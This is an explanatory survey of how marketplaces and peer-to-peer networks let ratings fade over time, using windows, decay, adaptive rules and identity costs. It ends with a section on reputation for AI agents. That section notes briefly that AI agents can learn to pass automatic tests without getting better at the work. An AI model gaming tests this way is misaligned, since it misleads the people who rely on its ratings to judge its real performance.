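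Amazon divides a seller's positive ratings (four or five stars) by all ratings, so a three-star rating lowers the score. Amazon's *About Feedback Manager* lists this percentage for the last 30, 90 and 365 days and for the seller's lifetime. Buyers see the 365-day figure if the seller has more than ten ratings from that period, and the lifetime figure if there are fewer than ten. In the Amazon forum thread *Feedback rating display question*, a seller asked whether sellers can choose between the two, and another user replied that Amazon decides automatically.

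Switching from past-year to lifetime ratings when a seller has few recent ones can hide a bad year. Suppose a seller has 1,000 lifetime ratings, 97% of them positive, but only 11 from the past year, four of them negative. Buyers see the past-year score of 64%. If two of the recent positive ratings then pass the one-year mark, the past-year score falls to 56% (five of nine), but buyers now see the lifetime score of 97%.

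Amazon uses a much shorter window to evaluate its sellers, who must keep their order defect rate below 1% over a 60-day period. This rate includes negative feedback and buyers' claims. An Amazon employee says in *Why are Some Seller Feedbacks for 60 days Other for Lifetime?* that feedback stays on the account after that but no longer affects it. A user explains in *Order Defect Rate* that the period ends 14 days before the current date because buyers need time to receive their orders and complain. A bad order therefore counts from about two weeks until about ten and a half weeks after the buyer places it.

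### Windows that depend on how much an agent sells

A driver's score on Uber is the average rating from their latest 500 rated trips (Uber, *Understand and improve your driver rating*). Uber doesn't count low ratings for problems outside the driver's control, such as traffic (Uber, *How ratings work*).

Once the 500-rating window is full, a one-star rating in place of a five-star rating lowers a driver's average by 4/500, or 0.008 stars, until the driver has completed 500 more rated trips. That takes 50 days for a driver with ten rated trips a day and almost two years for one with five a week. Established drivers are all scored on the same number of ratings, but a part-time driver's ratings are much older than a full-time driver's.

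eBay lets sales volume set the length of a time window when it assigns seller levels, which are separate from feedback. Under eBay's *Seller standards policy* for the UK, the company checks every seller on the 20th of each month for cancelled orders and for complaints that the seller failed to resolve. It looks back three months if the seller had more than 400 transactions in that time, and twelve months if the seller had fewer. The aim is a fair sample. Three months may give a busy seller a thousand transactions, while an occasional seller may need a year to reach a hundred.

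eBay rates a seller Below Standard if more than 2% of transactions have defects and these involve more than four buyers. It may then restrict the account or charge higher fees. Other users can't see a seller's level unless it is Top Rated, the highest.

The cut-off at 400 transactions can also make a seller's defect rate jump. Suppose a seller had 1,600 transactions in the past year and cancelled 40 of them five months ago, all with different buyers. If 399 of the transactions were in the last three months, the seller is judged on the full year and fails with a defect rate of 2.5%. Two more sales would shorten the window to three months and lower the rate to zero.

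### The best of three windows

The freelance marketplace Upwork calculates a Job Success Score over 6, 12 and 24 months and displays the best of the three. *How is my Job Success Score calculated* gives the formula only in outline, as successful outcomes minus negative ones, divided by all outcomes. Upwork updates the scores daily. Under an earlier scheme, described in *How Job Success Score is Calculated*, it updated them every two weeks and included a fourth, "trending" score based on the freelancer's most recent work.

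Suppose a freelancer completes one contract a month for two years, and only the last two go badly. The outline formula gives a score of 33% over six months, 67% over twelve and 83% over twenty-four, and clients see the highest, 83%. If the next six months go well, the six-month score rises to 100%, and clients see that score instead.

Upwork's rule protects freelancers from a single bad spell. But it also gives new clients less warning when a good freelancer gets worse, and lets someone who cheats occasionally return to a perfect score after six clean months. The reverse approach, publishing the lower of a short-term and a long-term average, makes scores fall quickly and recover slowly.

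### Scores that favour recent reviews

Amazon calculates product stars differently from seller feedback. According to GeekWire's *Amazon changes its influential formula for calculating product ratings*, the stars were a plain average until 2015, when Amazon introduced a machine-learned model that gives newer reviews more weight. Amazon keeps the formula secret, but in late 2026 it still gave newer reviews and verified purchases more weight, on the grounds that products can improve or decline over time.

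One seller's complaint gives a rough idea of how strong the weighting can be. In *Just one no-text 1\*, review (with 29 positive reviews!)*, Seller_rbvxIsXcdgsbm reports having a product with 29 ratings that averaged about 4.4 stars. A single one-star rating cut the score to 3.3, compared with 4.3 under a plain average, and Amazon then showed 33% of the ratings as one-star.

Both of the new figures make sense if the newest rating had a third of the total weight. Exponential decay with a factor of 0.67, a half-life of 1.7 ratings, would produce this, and so would a window containing only three ratings, of one, four and five stars. Whether a purchase was verified also affects the weights, so the rule can't be identified from this case. An Amazon employee replied that the company couldn't provide further details.

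Booking.com changed how it calculates hotel scores in January 2025. *The weight of a review* (Mellinas, Di Nolfo-Aiassa and Martin-Fuentes, 2025), a study using 100 Spanish hotels, reports that the site used to take the plain average of three years of reviews and now gives recent ones more weight. Reviews still count for only three years, according to Holidu's *How does Booking.com calculate the review score?* Revenue Hub, a trade site, describes the weights as falling in steps, with reviews from the past year counting most and those from two to three years ago counting least.

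Suppose the three years, from newest to oldest, have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and two hotels each get the same number of reviews every year. A hotel whose average improves from 7 to 8 to 9 would score 8.3, and one that declines from 9 to 8 to 7 would score 7.7. Without the weights, both would score 8.0. According to Hospitality Net's *Booking.com’s new review scoring explained*, scores now fluctuate more often and reflect improvements sooner.

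Some changes are too sudden for any average to handle well. Which?'s *Warning of Booking.com holiday home ‘scams’* describes a static caravan whose latest 15 reviewers had all either called it a scam, failed to get in or given it the lowest mark. The caravan seemed to have closed, but it still scored 4.6 out of 10 and could be booked. If those 15 reviews all gave 1 and earlier ones averaged 8, the 15 made up about half of the total weight. A lower score would have warned guests better, but they needed the site to remove the listing.

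The table compares the rules. Most of the help pages are undated, so it gives a date only where one is known.

| Score | What counts | Measured in | Older ratings | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay feedback percentage | Last 12 months | Time | Stay on the profile | Public |
| eBay UK seller level | Last 3 or 12 months of transactions | Time, with the length set by sales | Not based on ratings | Public |
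| Amazon seller feedback | Last 12 months, or lifetime if there are few recent ratings | Time | Stay in the lifetime total | Public |
| Amazon order defect rate | 60 days | Time | Feedback stays on the account | Public |
| Amazon product stars (late 2026) | Newer reviews count more | Undisclosed | Count for less | Secret |
| Uber driver rating | Latest 500 rated trips | Transactions | Leave the average | Public |
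| Upwork Job Success Score | Best of 6, 12 and 24 months | Time | Leave the score after 24 months | Outline only |
| Booking.com review score (since January 2025) | Last 3 years, recent reviews count more | Time | May disappear after 36 months | Outline only |
| Catawiki feedback score | Last 12 months | Time | Leave the score | Public |

### Why sites use windows

Smooth decay predicts slightly better than a window when quality drifts steadily, and it needs less storage. Marketplaces still prefer windows but rarely explain why. Judging from disputes on their forums, one reason may be that a seller can check a windowed score by counting ratings.

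An eBay user called comrog, in the thread *FEEDBACK PERCENTAGE REVISION AFTER ONE YEAR*, had 44 positive ratings and one negative in the past year and expected a score of 97.8%, but eBay showed 97.1%. Another user explained that several of the positive ratings came from the same person in the same week, so eBay counted only 34 of the 44, and 34/35 is 97.1%.

In *Lifetime Feedbacks Reducing at 1 per Month* (2026), Seller_19xPhE8YgkmxW reported that a lifetime total of 1,065 ratings had fallen to 1,064. Amazon's support staff replied that ratings move between the 30-day, 90-day, 365-day and lifetime periods as they age. The seller pointed out that this can't reduce a lifetime total. The seller also disputed the other causes that support suggested, such as automatic removal of feedback that breaks the rules.

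Neither seller could have made that argument about Amazon's product stars. The owner of the product that fell to 3.3 stars knew every rating it had received and still couldn't work out the score. A site could publish its decay factor so that sellers could check the result, but "34 of your last 35 ratings were positive" is much easier to follow than a ratio of two weighted sums, and it also lets the seller see that there is one rating worth appealing.

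### When an old rating drops out

The drawback of a window is that a rating stops counting all at once. The seller comrog's score will rise from 97.1% to 100% when the negative rating expires, if no new one arrives, although nothing about the seller will have changed that day. The seller wanted to know the exact date to make sure the rating expired on time.

The next table compares a twelve-month window with exponential decay for a seller who gets 35 ratings a year at a steady rate, all positive except one. The decay has a half-life of six months.

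| Months since the negative rating | Twelve-month window | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| 6 | 97.1% | 98.1% |
| 11 | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| 13 | 100% | 99.1% |
| 24 | 100% | 99.8% |

With the window, the seller's score doesn't improve during eleven months of good service, then recovers fully all at once. A seller who wants a perfect score might still prefer the window, because the score never fully recovers under decay.

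A score can also fall when ratings expire at the edge of the window. Suppose a seller has 50 ratings in the window, one of them negative, and then stops selling. If 25 of the positive ratings expire before the negative one, the score falls from 98% to 96%. Upwork freelancers face the same problem. *Why did my JSS change*, a copy of the site's help text, explains that a score can change "even without recent activity". A contract leaves the six-month score when it is six months and one day old. With exponential decay and no fixed starting values, an idle agent's score would stay the same.

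When eBay redesigned a seller badge to put more weight on shipping and unresolved claims, sellers adjusted their behaviour around the new published thresholds, according to a 2025 study by Hui, Jin and Liu, reported in *Changing a marketplace trust badge can change what sellers prioritize* (Nordqvist, 2026). Sellers who know when a bad rating will expire could plan around that date too, but the study looked at which measures counted and did not test the length of a rating window.

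### The first negative rating on eBay

The value of removing an old bad rating depends on how much harm it does while it counts. Cabral and Hortacsu (2004), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, studied this harm using the feedback histories of a panel of eBay sellers. The histories didn't include sales, so they used the number of ratings each seller received as a proxy for sales. They then compared each seller's growth before and after its first negative rating, so differences between large and small sellers could not explain the result.

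In the version published in 2010, weekly sales grew by 5% before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% after it. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first one but had much less effect on sales.

The effect may be weaker because buyers learn most from the first failure. Suppose buyers think a seller with a clean record has an 80% chance of being excellent, failing on 0.1% of sales, and a 20% chance of being ordinary, failing on 2%. A negative rating is twenty times as likely from an ordinary seller, so each one divides the odds that the seller is excellent by twenty.

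| Negative ratings | Chance that the seller is excellent | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 17% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 2.0% |

After the second negative rating, buyers are almost sure that the seller is ordinary, and a third tells them very little.

In Cabral and Hortacsu's model, later negative ratings arrive faster because sellers put in less effort after the first one. A seller with a clean record has a lot to lose from a bad rating, but less to lose once they have received one. Sellers with worse records are also more likely to leave the market, and some may return under a new identity.

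However, seeing a negative rating may also change how later buyers rate. Hui and colleagues studied negative ratings that eBay buyers had left by mistake and that later disappeared from the record. Bad service didn't cause these ratings, so they allow a cleaner test of how a negative rating affects later buyers. While the mistaken rating was visible, later buyers were more likely to leave a rating, and those ratings were more likely to be negative. In their model, a buyer who is less sure about a seller learns more from the transaction and so has more to report.

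Some of the 25% acceleration could therefore come from buyers reporting more often, even if sellers worked just as hard as before. A rise in the share of buyers who leave ratings would also make sales look higher than they are, so the true fall in sales after a first negative rating may have been larger than estimated from the number of ratings.

Another weakness of a before-and-after comparison is that taking on too many orders may lead to both a complaint and lost sales, without the complaint causing the loss. A direct test of the window would follow sellers when their only negative rating expires. Sales should recover then if buyers go by the percentage, but barely change if they read the profile.

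### Purchases that nobody rates

A rating window contains only the ratings that buyers choose to leave. In simulations by Hui and colleagues, a new eBay seller has about 17 ratings after 25 transactions. Buyers are less willing to report bad experiences than good ones. They are also less likely to rate later transactions than earlier ones, so a lifetime average includes a larger share of a seller's early transactions than of later ones, even without weighting by age.

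In an eBay field experiment by Nosko and Tadelis, published in 2026, the site gave extra weight in its search results to sellers with a stronger transaction record. The measure of that record used all purchases as the denominator, including those without feedback. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *An eBay experiment found seller feedback could do more* that the change improved the quality of purchases and encouraged buyers to return.

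eBay has since taken nearly the opposite approach to silence in its public scores. Since the end of April 2025, UK sellers have received automatic positive feedback for orders that arrive on time with tracking and without a reported problem, according to eBay's *Updates to Feedback*. The rating appears seven days after delivery if the buyer hasn't left one, and it counts toward the percentage. A buyer who later leaves feedback replaces it.

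The two approaches can rank sellers in opposite orders. Suppose sellers A and B each made 1,000 sales in the past year. A's buyers left 400 ratings, 8 of them negative, and B's left 600, 12 of them negative.

| Score | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive share of ratings | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Positive ratings as a share of all sales | 39.2% | 58.8% |
| Positive share with automatic feedback for every unrated sale | 99.2% | 98.8% |

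If unhappy buyers tend to stay silent, B is probably the better seller, but automatic feedback ranks A first. It also makes each real complaint a smaller share of the ratings in the window. However, it credits sellers for deliveries that went well and keeps small sellers from being judged on only two or three ratings.

### How buyers use recent and overall ratings

Most people say they pay more attention to recent reviews, as in the survey by Dai and colleagues. Few studies observe people's choices when a recent score differs from a lifetime score, so it is harder to know what they do then.

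Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026), in *Beyond the Stars*, ran an online experiment on how people use an average rating and the number of ratings behind it. Participants chose between a safe payment and two quizzes that paid according to how well they did. They entered one after another, in groups of 30, and saw the ratings earlier participants had left.

Among participants who took a quiz, 70.5% chose the quiz with the higher average rating. They earned 25.5% more than those who did not. A larger lead in either the average or the number of ratings made people more likely to choose the higher-rated quiz.

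Amazon's seller scores combine a twelve-month percentage with a lifetime count. A seller with "98% positive over the past 12 months (5,000 total ratings)" may have only 50 ratings from the past year. Buyers who think the 98% is based on all 5,000 ratings will trust it too much. Showing the number of ratings from the same twelve months would avoid this.

The experiment also showed that when younger and older participants did best on different quizzes, the tastes of the first few raters influenced which quizzes later participants chose. Hiding a quiz's ratings until it had five ratings removed this influence, but outcomes then depended on which quiz reached five first, and average earnings did not improve. Discounting old ratings might not remove the influence of early raters, because early raters affect who chooses a product and therefore who rates it next.

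The quizzes stayed the same throughout, and participants saw a single average rating without dates. They had no reason to prefer newer ratings, so the results don't show how buyers would choose between a seller with better ratings over the past year and one with a better lifetime record.

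## How do peer-to-peer networks let trust fade?

A peer-to-peer network connects computers, called peers or nodes, that supply one another with files, storage or message delivery. Choosing a bad partner often leads to nothing worse than a fake file or a lost message, but peers must choose partners far more often than marketplace users do, and software usually makes the choice.

### What differs from a marketplace

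Many of these networks have no operator to collect ratings, so the peers store them for one another. *PeerTrust* (Xiong and Liu, 2004) assigns each peer's ratings to several other peers and uses digital signatures to detect tampering. Old ratings take up space on other peers' machines, which is a practical reason to keep only recent ones.

Machines can also produce many of the ratings. A phone can check whether a neighbouring phone passed on a message, and a storage network can request a piece of a file from a node and verify it. Evidence therefore arrives quickly, but so do false alarms, because a broken radio link can look like a refusal to pass on a message.

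A peer may need only to generate a new cryptographic key to get a new identity. Friedman and Resnick's analysis implies that a network therefore can't punish a peer so much that it is worse off than if it started again.

### EigenTrust: a global score without forgetting

One influential design for file sharing doesn't let trust fade at all. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), have each peer i keep a balance for every peer j it has downloaded from:

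sᵢⱼ = satisfactory downloads − unsatisfactory downloads

They modelled this on eBay's score, which they describe as a sum over the last six months, but left out the time limit. Each peer then sets negative balances to zero and divides the rest by their total, which gives shares cᵢⱼ that add up to 1. A peer's global score is the sum of the shares others give it, weighted by their own scores:

tⱼ = c₁ⱼt₁ + c₂ⱼt₂ + … + cₙⱼtₙ

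The scores that satisfy all these equations at once form an eigenvector of the matrix of shares, hence the name. Peers find the scores by recalculating repeatedly, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 peers. The full version reserves part of everyone's trust for a few peers known to be reliable, so that a group of cheats can't raise its scores just by praising its own members.

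Suppose peer A has a balance of 10 with both B and C, B divides its trust equally between A and C, and C trusts only A. Without the reserved trust, the scores are 0.44 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.33 for C. If B then sends A five fake files in a row, A's balance with B drops to 5 and B's score drops to 0.15. B keeps more than two thirds of its score, and its score would be the same if the fake files had come before the good ones.

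Time still matters indirectly, because the shares are relative and an idle peer's share can fall even if no rule discounts its record. If A instead downloads 20 more good files from C and none from B, B's share of A's trust falls from a half to a quarter.

Newcomers start with the lowest possible score, 0, so a peer can't raise its score by changing its name. But a new name can still help a peer by erasing a negative balance behind its score. A peer with a balance of −10 needs 11 good uploads to the same partner before that partner gives it any trust, while a newcomer needs one. To let newcomers prove themselves, Kamvar and colleagues give each request a 10% chance of going to a peer with a score of 0. Otherwise, a peer's chance of selection is proportional to its score. If requests always went to the highest-scoring peer, that peer would eventually receive almost every request it could answer.

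In one set of simulations, 63 good peers shared a network with attackers that always uploaded fake files and made up as much as 70% of all peers. With EigenTrust, about 10% of downloads were fake, including the 5% caused by honest mistakes. In other simulations, the attackers praised one another, uploaded fakes at a fixed rate, or divided the work between well-behaved and badly behaved peers. No attacker built up a good score and then changed its behaviour, so these tests don't show how well EigenTrust handles a peer that turns bad.

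### PeerTrust: a window that shrinks when behaviour worsens

Xiong and Liu designed PeerTrust partly to handle peers that alternate between building a reputation and exploiting it. PeerTrust averages satisfaction over a recent window, weighted by each rater's credibility, and calculates a second average over a shorter window. It uses the shorter-window average as the score if that average is lower by more than a set threshold, and the longer-window average otherwise.

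Their simulation used windows of 100 and 20 transactions. The table follows a peer with a perfect record that commits 20 frauds in a row and then behaves honestly, assuming a threshold of 0.1.

| Stage | Latest 100 | Latest 20 | PeerTrust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 frauds | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After 3 frauds | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| After 20 frauds | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| After 13 honest transactions | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
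| After 14 honest transactions | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| After 100 honest transactions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score drops quickly, but it jumps from 0.65 to 0.80 as soon as the two averages are close enough. A partner who accepts anyone with a score of at least 0.8 would return after 14 honest transactions, but would never have left if the score used only the long window.

Always publishing the lower of two averages penalizes honest peers, and the threshold removes most of that penalty. With the threshold, the short average would replace the score of a peer with a constant 90% success rate only about 5% of the time.

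Xiong and Liu tested the rule on a single dishonest peer in an otherwise honest community, with no false ratings. The peer had to put as much into rebuilding its reputation as it had gained by exploiting it when the window was fixed, and more when the window was adaptive. They caution that no such rule can fully prevent a one-time attack by a peer with a long good record, and that a peer can still discard its identity.

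### TrustGuard: current score, history and recent change

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard* (2005), borrow from control engineering, where a controller often responds to a measurement's current value, its past average and its rate of change. For each time interval they compute

trust value = α × R + β × H + γ × (R − H)

R is the average rating in the current interval, and H is a weighted average over a fixed number of earlier intervals. The last term responds to change, and γ is larger when behaviour is getting worse than when it is improving.

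One simulation used α = 0.2, β = 0.8, and a γ of 0.2 for declines and 0.05 for improvements. A peer with a perfect history that suddenly fails every request drops from 1 to 0.6 in one interval, while a peer with the worst possible history that suddenly behaves perfectly rises only from 0 to 0.25. (Srivatsa and colleagues recommend a γ for declines that is larger than β, but these settings do the opposite.)

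Srivatsa and colleagues measure how much a peer loses by oscillating as its actual behaviour minus its trust value, averaged over a long period. The result is positive if the peer behaves better than its score indicates. For an ordinary average it is about zero, however fast old ratings fade, because each interval's behaviour eventually enters the score with a total weight of 1. Over a full cycle, the average score therefore equals the average behaviour. Their simulations also showed this, and it matches the result for PeerTrust's fixed window. By this measure, changing the speed of forgetting isn't enough to penalise oscillation, and the rule has to respond differently to falls and rises.

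TrustGuard can also do this through H, by weighting each past interval by 1/R. This turns H into a harmonic mean, which low values dominate. Nine intervals at 1 and one at 0.1 have a plain average of 0.91 but a harmonic mean of 0.53. The formula needs a minimum value for R, because a rating of 0 would cause division by zero.

When a peer switched behaviour every 10 intervals, its costs under histories of 5, 10 and 15 intervals were in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. A longer history therefore seems to deter oscillation, although α and β also differed between the shortest and longest histories. An attacker that knows the history length can limit its costs by matching its cycle to that length. Attackers also had lower costs when they switched at regular intervals than when they switched at random times or changed gradually.

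Long histories take up storage, so TrustGuard summarises older intervals more coarsely. It keeps one value for the latest interval, one for the two before it, one for the four before those, and so on, so eight values cover 255 intervals. One test used a peer that changed its behaviour every 100 intervals. A plain history of the last 10 intervals let the peer recover from a long bad spell within 10 intervals, while the eight values preserved much more of its past. Srivatsa and colleagues note that a peer could still erase a bad past by behaving well for about 256 intervals.

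### CORE: more weight for older observations

Michiardi and Molva (2001) make the opposite choice in *CORE*, a system for mobile ad hoc networks, in which phones or other wireless devices pass on one another's messages without fixed equipment. Each device listens to check whether each neighbour does its share, records +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and refuses requests from devices with a negative score.

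One model uses a weighted average that favours older observations, on the grounds that a recent failure may be due to a broken link or a low battery and so should barely affect the score. Devices also share only positive reports about one another, so that an attacker can't get an innocent device excluded by spreading complaints.

Michiardi and Molva don't specify the weights. The table assumes a device keeps ten observations, with weights that are either equal or change by a factor of 0.9 from one observation to the next. The neighbour has a perfect record until it fails.

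| Observations with the most weight | Score after one failure | Failures in a row before the score is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0.69 | 4 |
| None (equal weights) | 0.80 | 6 |
| Oldest | 0.88 | 7 |

Favouring older observations softens the initial effect of a failure, as intended. But the failure then gains weight as it ages, so it lowers the score most when it is least relevant. After nine more successes, the failure is the oldest of the ten observations, and the score has fallen from 0.88 to 0.69.

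Buchegger and Le Boudec, who also designed for mobile networks, fade old evidence so that a reformed node can recover and a node can't suddenly exploit its good record. They and CORE's designers disagree about what a recent failure probably means. A score should change slowly if recent failures are usually bad luck, but fast if they often mark a change in behaviour.

However, the possibility of bad luck justifies only a long memory with nearly equal weights, because old observations are no more informative than new ones, even for a node that never changes. CORE's concern about brief faults is reasonable, but slower fading would address it without giving old faults more weight than new ones.

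### Penalties in working networks

Three working networks use exponential decay. In all of them, the number of steps until a quantity has fallen to a tenth is

n = ln(0.1) / ln(r)

where r is the decay factor. For r = 0.9, this gives 21.9, so the quantity is below a tenth after 22 steps.

**GossipSub**, part of the libp2p networking library, spreads messages through blockchain networks such as Flow and Tezos. Each node scores its own neighbours. According to libp2p's *gossipsub.score.PeerScoreParams*, one counter goes up when a neighbour breaks certain rules, for example by advertising a message and then not sending it. The counter shrinks at regular intervals, and the penalty is proportional to its square.

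Squaring the counter makes the penalty for repeated offences much larger, but also makes it fade twice as fast. With r = 0.9 and no minimum threshold, a counter of 10 gives a penalty of 100 units. After 11 intervals the counter is 3.1 and the penalty is 9.8, less than a tenth of the original. The counter takes 22 intervals to fall below a tenth of its starting value.

Each network chooses its own settings. In Flow's *GossipSub App Specific Score*, the default decay interval is one minute, and a score resets to zero once it has decayed below 0.01. According to Flow's configuration file, a shorter interval could let a malicious node recover too soon. At r = 0.9, the squared penalty would fall to a tenth of its original value in 11 minutes. GossipSub also has a setting for how long a node keeps a neighbour's counters after the neighbour disconnects, so the neighbour can't clear its record just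 by reconnecting.

**Storj** pays people to store encrypted data on their computers and audits them by requesting pieces of it. Storj's *Reputation scoring* adapts the beta reputation system with forgetting. In an August 2024 release, the *reputation* package sets the decay factor at 0.999 per audit and disqualifies nodes whose score falls below 0.96. The latest version no longer includes this package, so the settings may have changed.

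A new node starts with no failures and a weighted success count of 1,000, the most a perfect node can have, since 1/(1 − 0.999) is 1,000. If it then fails n audits in a row, its score is 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 0.96 at the 41st failure. This agrees with the estimate of about 40 in the forum thread *Tuning audit scoring*.

The decay factor used to be 0.95 and the cut-off 0.6, so ten failures in a row were enough to disqualify a node. Storj changed the settings after operators complained that large swings in scores were disqualifying nodes unfairly. The new rule tolerates a bad run better but is stricter about steady losses. A node that fails 5% of audits settles at a score of around 0.95, which was safe under the old cut-off but is too low under the new one of 0.96. The stricter cut-off is workable because the longer memory averages out more of the noise. The drawback is that this node's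 expected score takes about 1,600 audits to fall below the cut-off.

Storj keeps a second score for unknown errors during audits. It suspends nodes whose score falls below 0.6 and gives them a week's grace period before disqualification. Storj once counted time offline per audit too, but its *Storage Node Downtime Tracking With Audits* describes how a short outage could ruin a frequently audited node's score. Storj now calculates the share of audits for which a node was online in each 12-hour period and averages the periods, so three hours offline has the same effect on the score whether Storj audits the node ten times in that period or a thousand.

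**Tor** hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through volunteers' computers, called relays. A small group of servers, the directory authorities, monitors the relays and labels the dependable ones. The authorities once relied on relays to report their own uptime. When the Tor Project proposed changing this, it pointed out that a malicious relay could exaggerate its uptime to attract traffic.

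A relay counts as stable under the Tor Project's *Assigning flags in a vote* if its average time between failures is at least a week or at least the median for active relays. Older periods of uptime count for less in this average. The source code for Tor 0.4.9.0 multiplies their weight by 0.95 every 12 hours, so a period's weight falls to a tenth after 22.5 days and to less than 5% after 30 days.

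To become a guard, the first relay on a user's route, a relay must also have been online for a high share of the time, with older periods again counting for less. If the same decay rate applies, a long-running relay that goes offline for a day drops from 100% to about 90% and needs 15.5 days of continuous uptime to get back above 98%. The 98% level was one of the thresholds in a 2011 Tor report quoted in *how is the weighted fractional uptime of a tor relay calculated*. The current specification compares relays with the median instead.

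### How networks and marketplaces compare

| | Marketplaces | Working peer-to-peer networks |
|---|---|---|
| Time scale | 60 days to 3 years for most scores | Minutes in GossipSub, weeks in Tor, thousands of audits in Storj |
| What makes old evidence fade | Usually the calendar | A timer in GossipSub and Tor, each new audit in Storj |
| Do penalties fade like credits? | Usually, since both leave the window at the same age | Yes in Tor and Storj, but GossipSub squares its penalties |
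| Cost of a new identity | Loss of the ratings on the old account | Ranges from almost nothing to a financial deposit or weeks of service |

Peer-to-peer networks can discard old evidence faster than marketplaces because they collect new evidence faster. A node that exchanges hundreds of messages a minute soon replaces the evidence it discards, while a seller with one rating a month does not. The harm caused by a failure also differs between networks. Losing a message usually does little harm, so GossipSub can give a neighbour another chance within minutes. Storj, where trusting a node again won't recover a customer's lost data, takes past behaviour into account for much longer.

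What triggers the fading matters most when an agent is inactive. A GossipSub penalty fades even if the offender does nothing, so a misbehaving node can recover by waiting. A Storj node has to pass audits to improve its score. At 100 audits a day, a failure's weight takes about 23 days to fall to a tenth of its original value, and at 10 audits a day it takes about 230 days. Marketplace windows resemble GossipSub because a seller's bad ratings expire even if the seller makes no new sales.

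Good and bad behavior can count differently even when they decay at the same rate. GossipSub squares penalties and caps the credit for good service, so large penalties outweigh credits. Storj's penalties and credits fade together, but the cut-off makes a long run of failures irreversible in practice. When Storj reset its nodes' scores in the change to 0.999, it excluded disqualified nodes. Most marketplace scores count good and bad ratings the same way, although an operator can suspend a seller separately.

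Networks put more effort into discouraging new identities, because a key is easier to replace than a shop. GossipSub penalises nodes that share an internet address once their number exceeds a set limit, and the penalty grows with the square of the excess. Tor accepts at most two relays per address and by default expects a guard to have been around for a few weeks, or for longer than at least an eighth of active relays. Flow ejects nodes without a valid identity backed by a deposit. In BTFS, another storage network, a node's age makes up 20% of its score, according to BTFS's *Node Reputation*, so an operator who starts again has to wait to regain that credit.

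Storj instead gives newcomers the best possible audit score and treats them as new until they have completed 100 audits. A node with a damaged score could therefore raise it by re-registering, but the loss of its established status discourages this.

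## What changes when the rated agents are AI systems?

An AI agent here is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks for people or other programs, often for payment. Its operator, the person or company that runs it, can instantly replace its model, instructions or tools, so earlier ratings may describe a different system. The operator can also run many copies, under one name or several, at almost no cost. Many of an AI agent's ratings come from automatic tests, which it can learn to pass without getting better at the work.

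### New versions under an old name

Suppose an operator installs a new version of an agent that has a long record and a 90% success rate. A scoring system can let the old ratings lose weight with age as usual, discard them, or keep their average but give it the weight of only a few ratings.

The table shows the typical error (root mean square) between each rule's score and the new version's true success rate, once that version has ten ratings. Smooth decay uses r = 0.95, partial carry-over counts the old average as five ratings, and the reset starts from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as in the beta reputation system.

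| New version's success rate | Smooth decay | Partial carry-over | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (no change) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Smooth decay does best when an update changes the agent little, and a reset does best when the update changes the agent a lot. If the new version succeeds only half the time, its score after ten ratings still averages 0.74 under smooth decay, compared with 0.63 under partial carry-over and 0.50 after a reset.

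When an AI agent is updated, how much weight its old ratings should keep depends on how much the success rate usually changes between versions. If a single rating has variance s² and the change has standard deviation d, an old average based on many ratings should count as s²/d² new ratings to minimize the expected squared error. At a 90% success rate, s² is 0.09, so the old average should count as nine ratings if d is 0.1 and as one if d is 0.3.

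A busy agent recovers quickly from a reset. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, point out that AI agents finish jobs faster than people and so collect feedback sooner. An agent that receives ten ratings an hour gets past the stage shown in the table within an hour, while one that receives a single rating a week takes more than two months.

Leaderboards that list each model version separately use a full reset, which works because their maintainers know when the version changed. In a marketplace, an agent's operator may not announce a change, or may announce a false one to clear a bad record. The marketplace could reset good records and keep bad ones, but then a repaired agent would wait longer for a fair score, and operators of good agents would have a reason to hide their updates.

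### Ranking agents by their call logs

*Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes a ranking for a "Web of Agents", in which AI agents find and hire one another. Each agent that hires another reports how many calls it made and how they went, including successes, quality, delay, cost and risk. The ranking multiplies the weight of each call by e^(−λ × age), the same exponential decay as in FIRE. The paper recommends a half-life of one to seven days, so a call from 30 days ago keeps at most about 5% of its original weight.

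The system uses these records to compute two PageRank-style scores for each agent, one for how much other agents use it (x) and one for how well it performs (y). The final score is proportional to xᵖ × y¹⁻ᵖ, where p sets the balance between usage and performance.

One simulation by Krishanamachari and Rajesh resembles a version change. It had 100 agents and three types of task, and ran for 40 reporting rounds. In round 18, a popular agent's success rate dropped by 0.2 on every task, and a specialist's rose by 0.07 on its best one. They tried half-lives of 4, 8 and 16 rounds. With a half-life of 4, the popular agent soon fell in the ranking and the specialist soon rose. Both moved more slowly and smoothly when the half-life was 16.

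The direction of this result is expected. The test gives little guidance on which half-life to choose, because it did not measure overall error or compare the results with a reset. The half-lives tested also differ from the recommended one to seven days, which is 24 to 168 rounds if agents report every hour, as Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest for marketplaces. In another of their simulations, where they expected quality to stay constant, a plain success rate picked slightly better agents than their ranking did, as theory predicts for agents that do not drift.

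### Agents that stop and come back

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a reputation system for AI agents that vote on what to accept into a shared knowledge base. An agent's score is α/(α + β), where α counts its good outcomes, such as votes that matched the final decision, and β counts its bad ones. Both start at 1. While an agent is inactive, both shrink by about 1% per round, which gives a half-life of 69 rounds.

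The starting values also fade, unlike in most beta systems, so an idle agent's score stays the same while the evidence behind it, α + β, shrinks. The table shows an agent with α = 19 and β = 1 whose next outcome is bad.

| Idle rounds before the bad outcome | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 69 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
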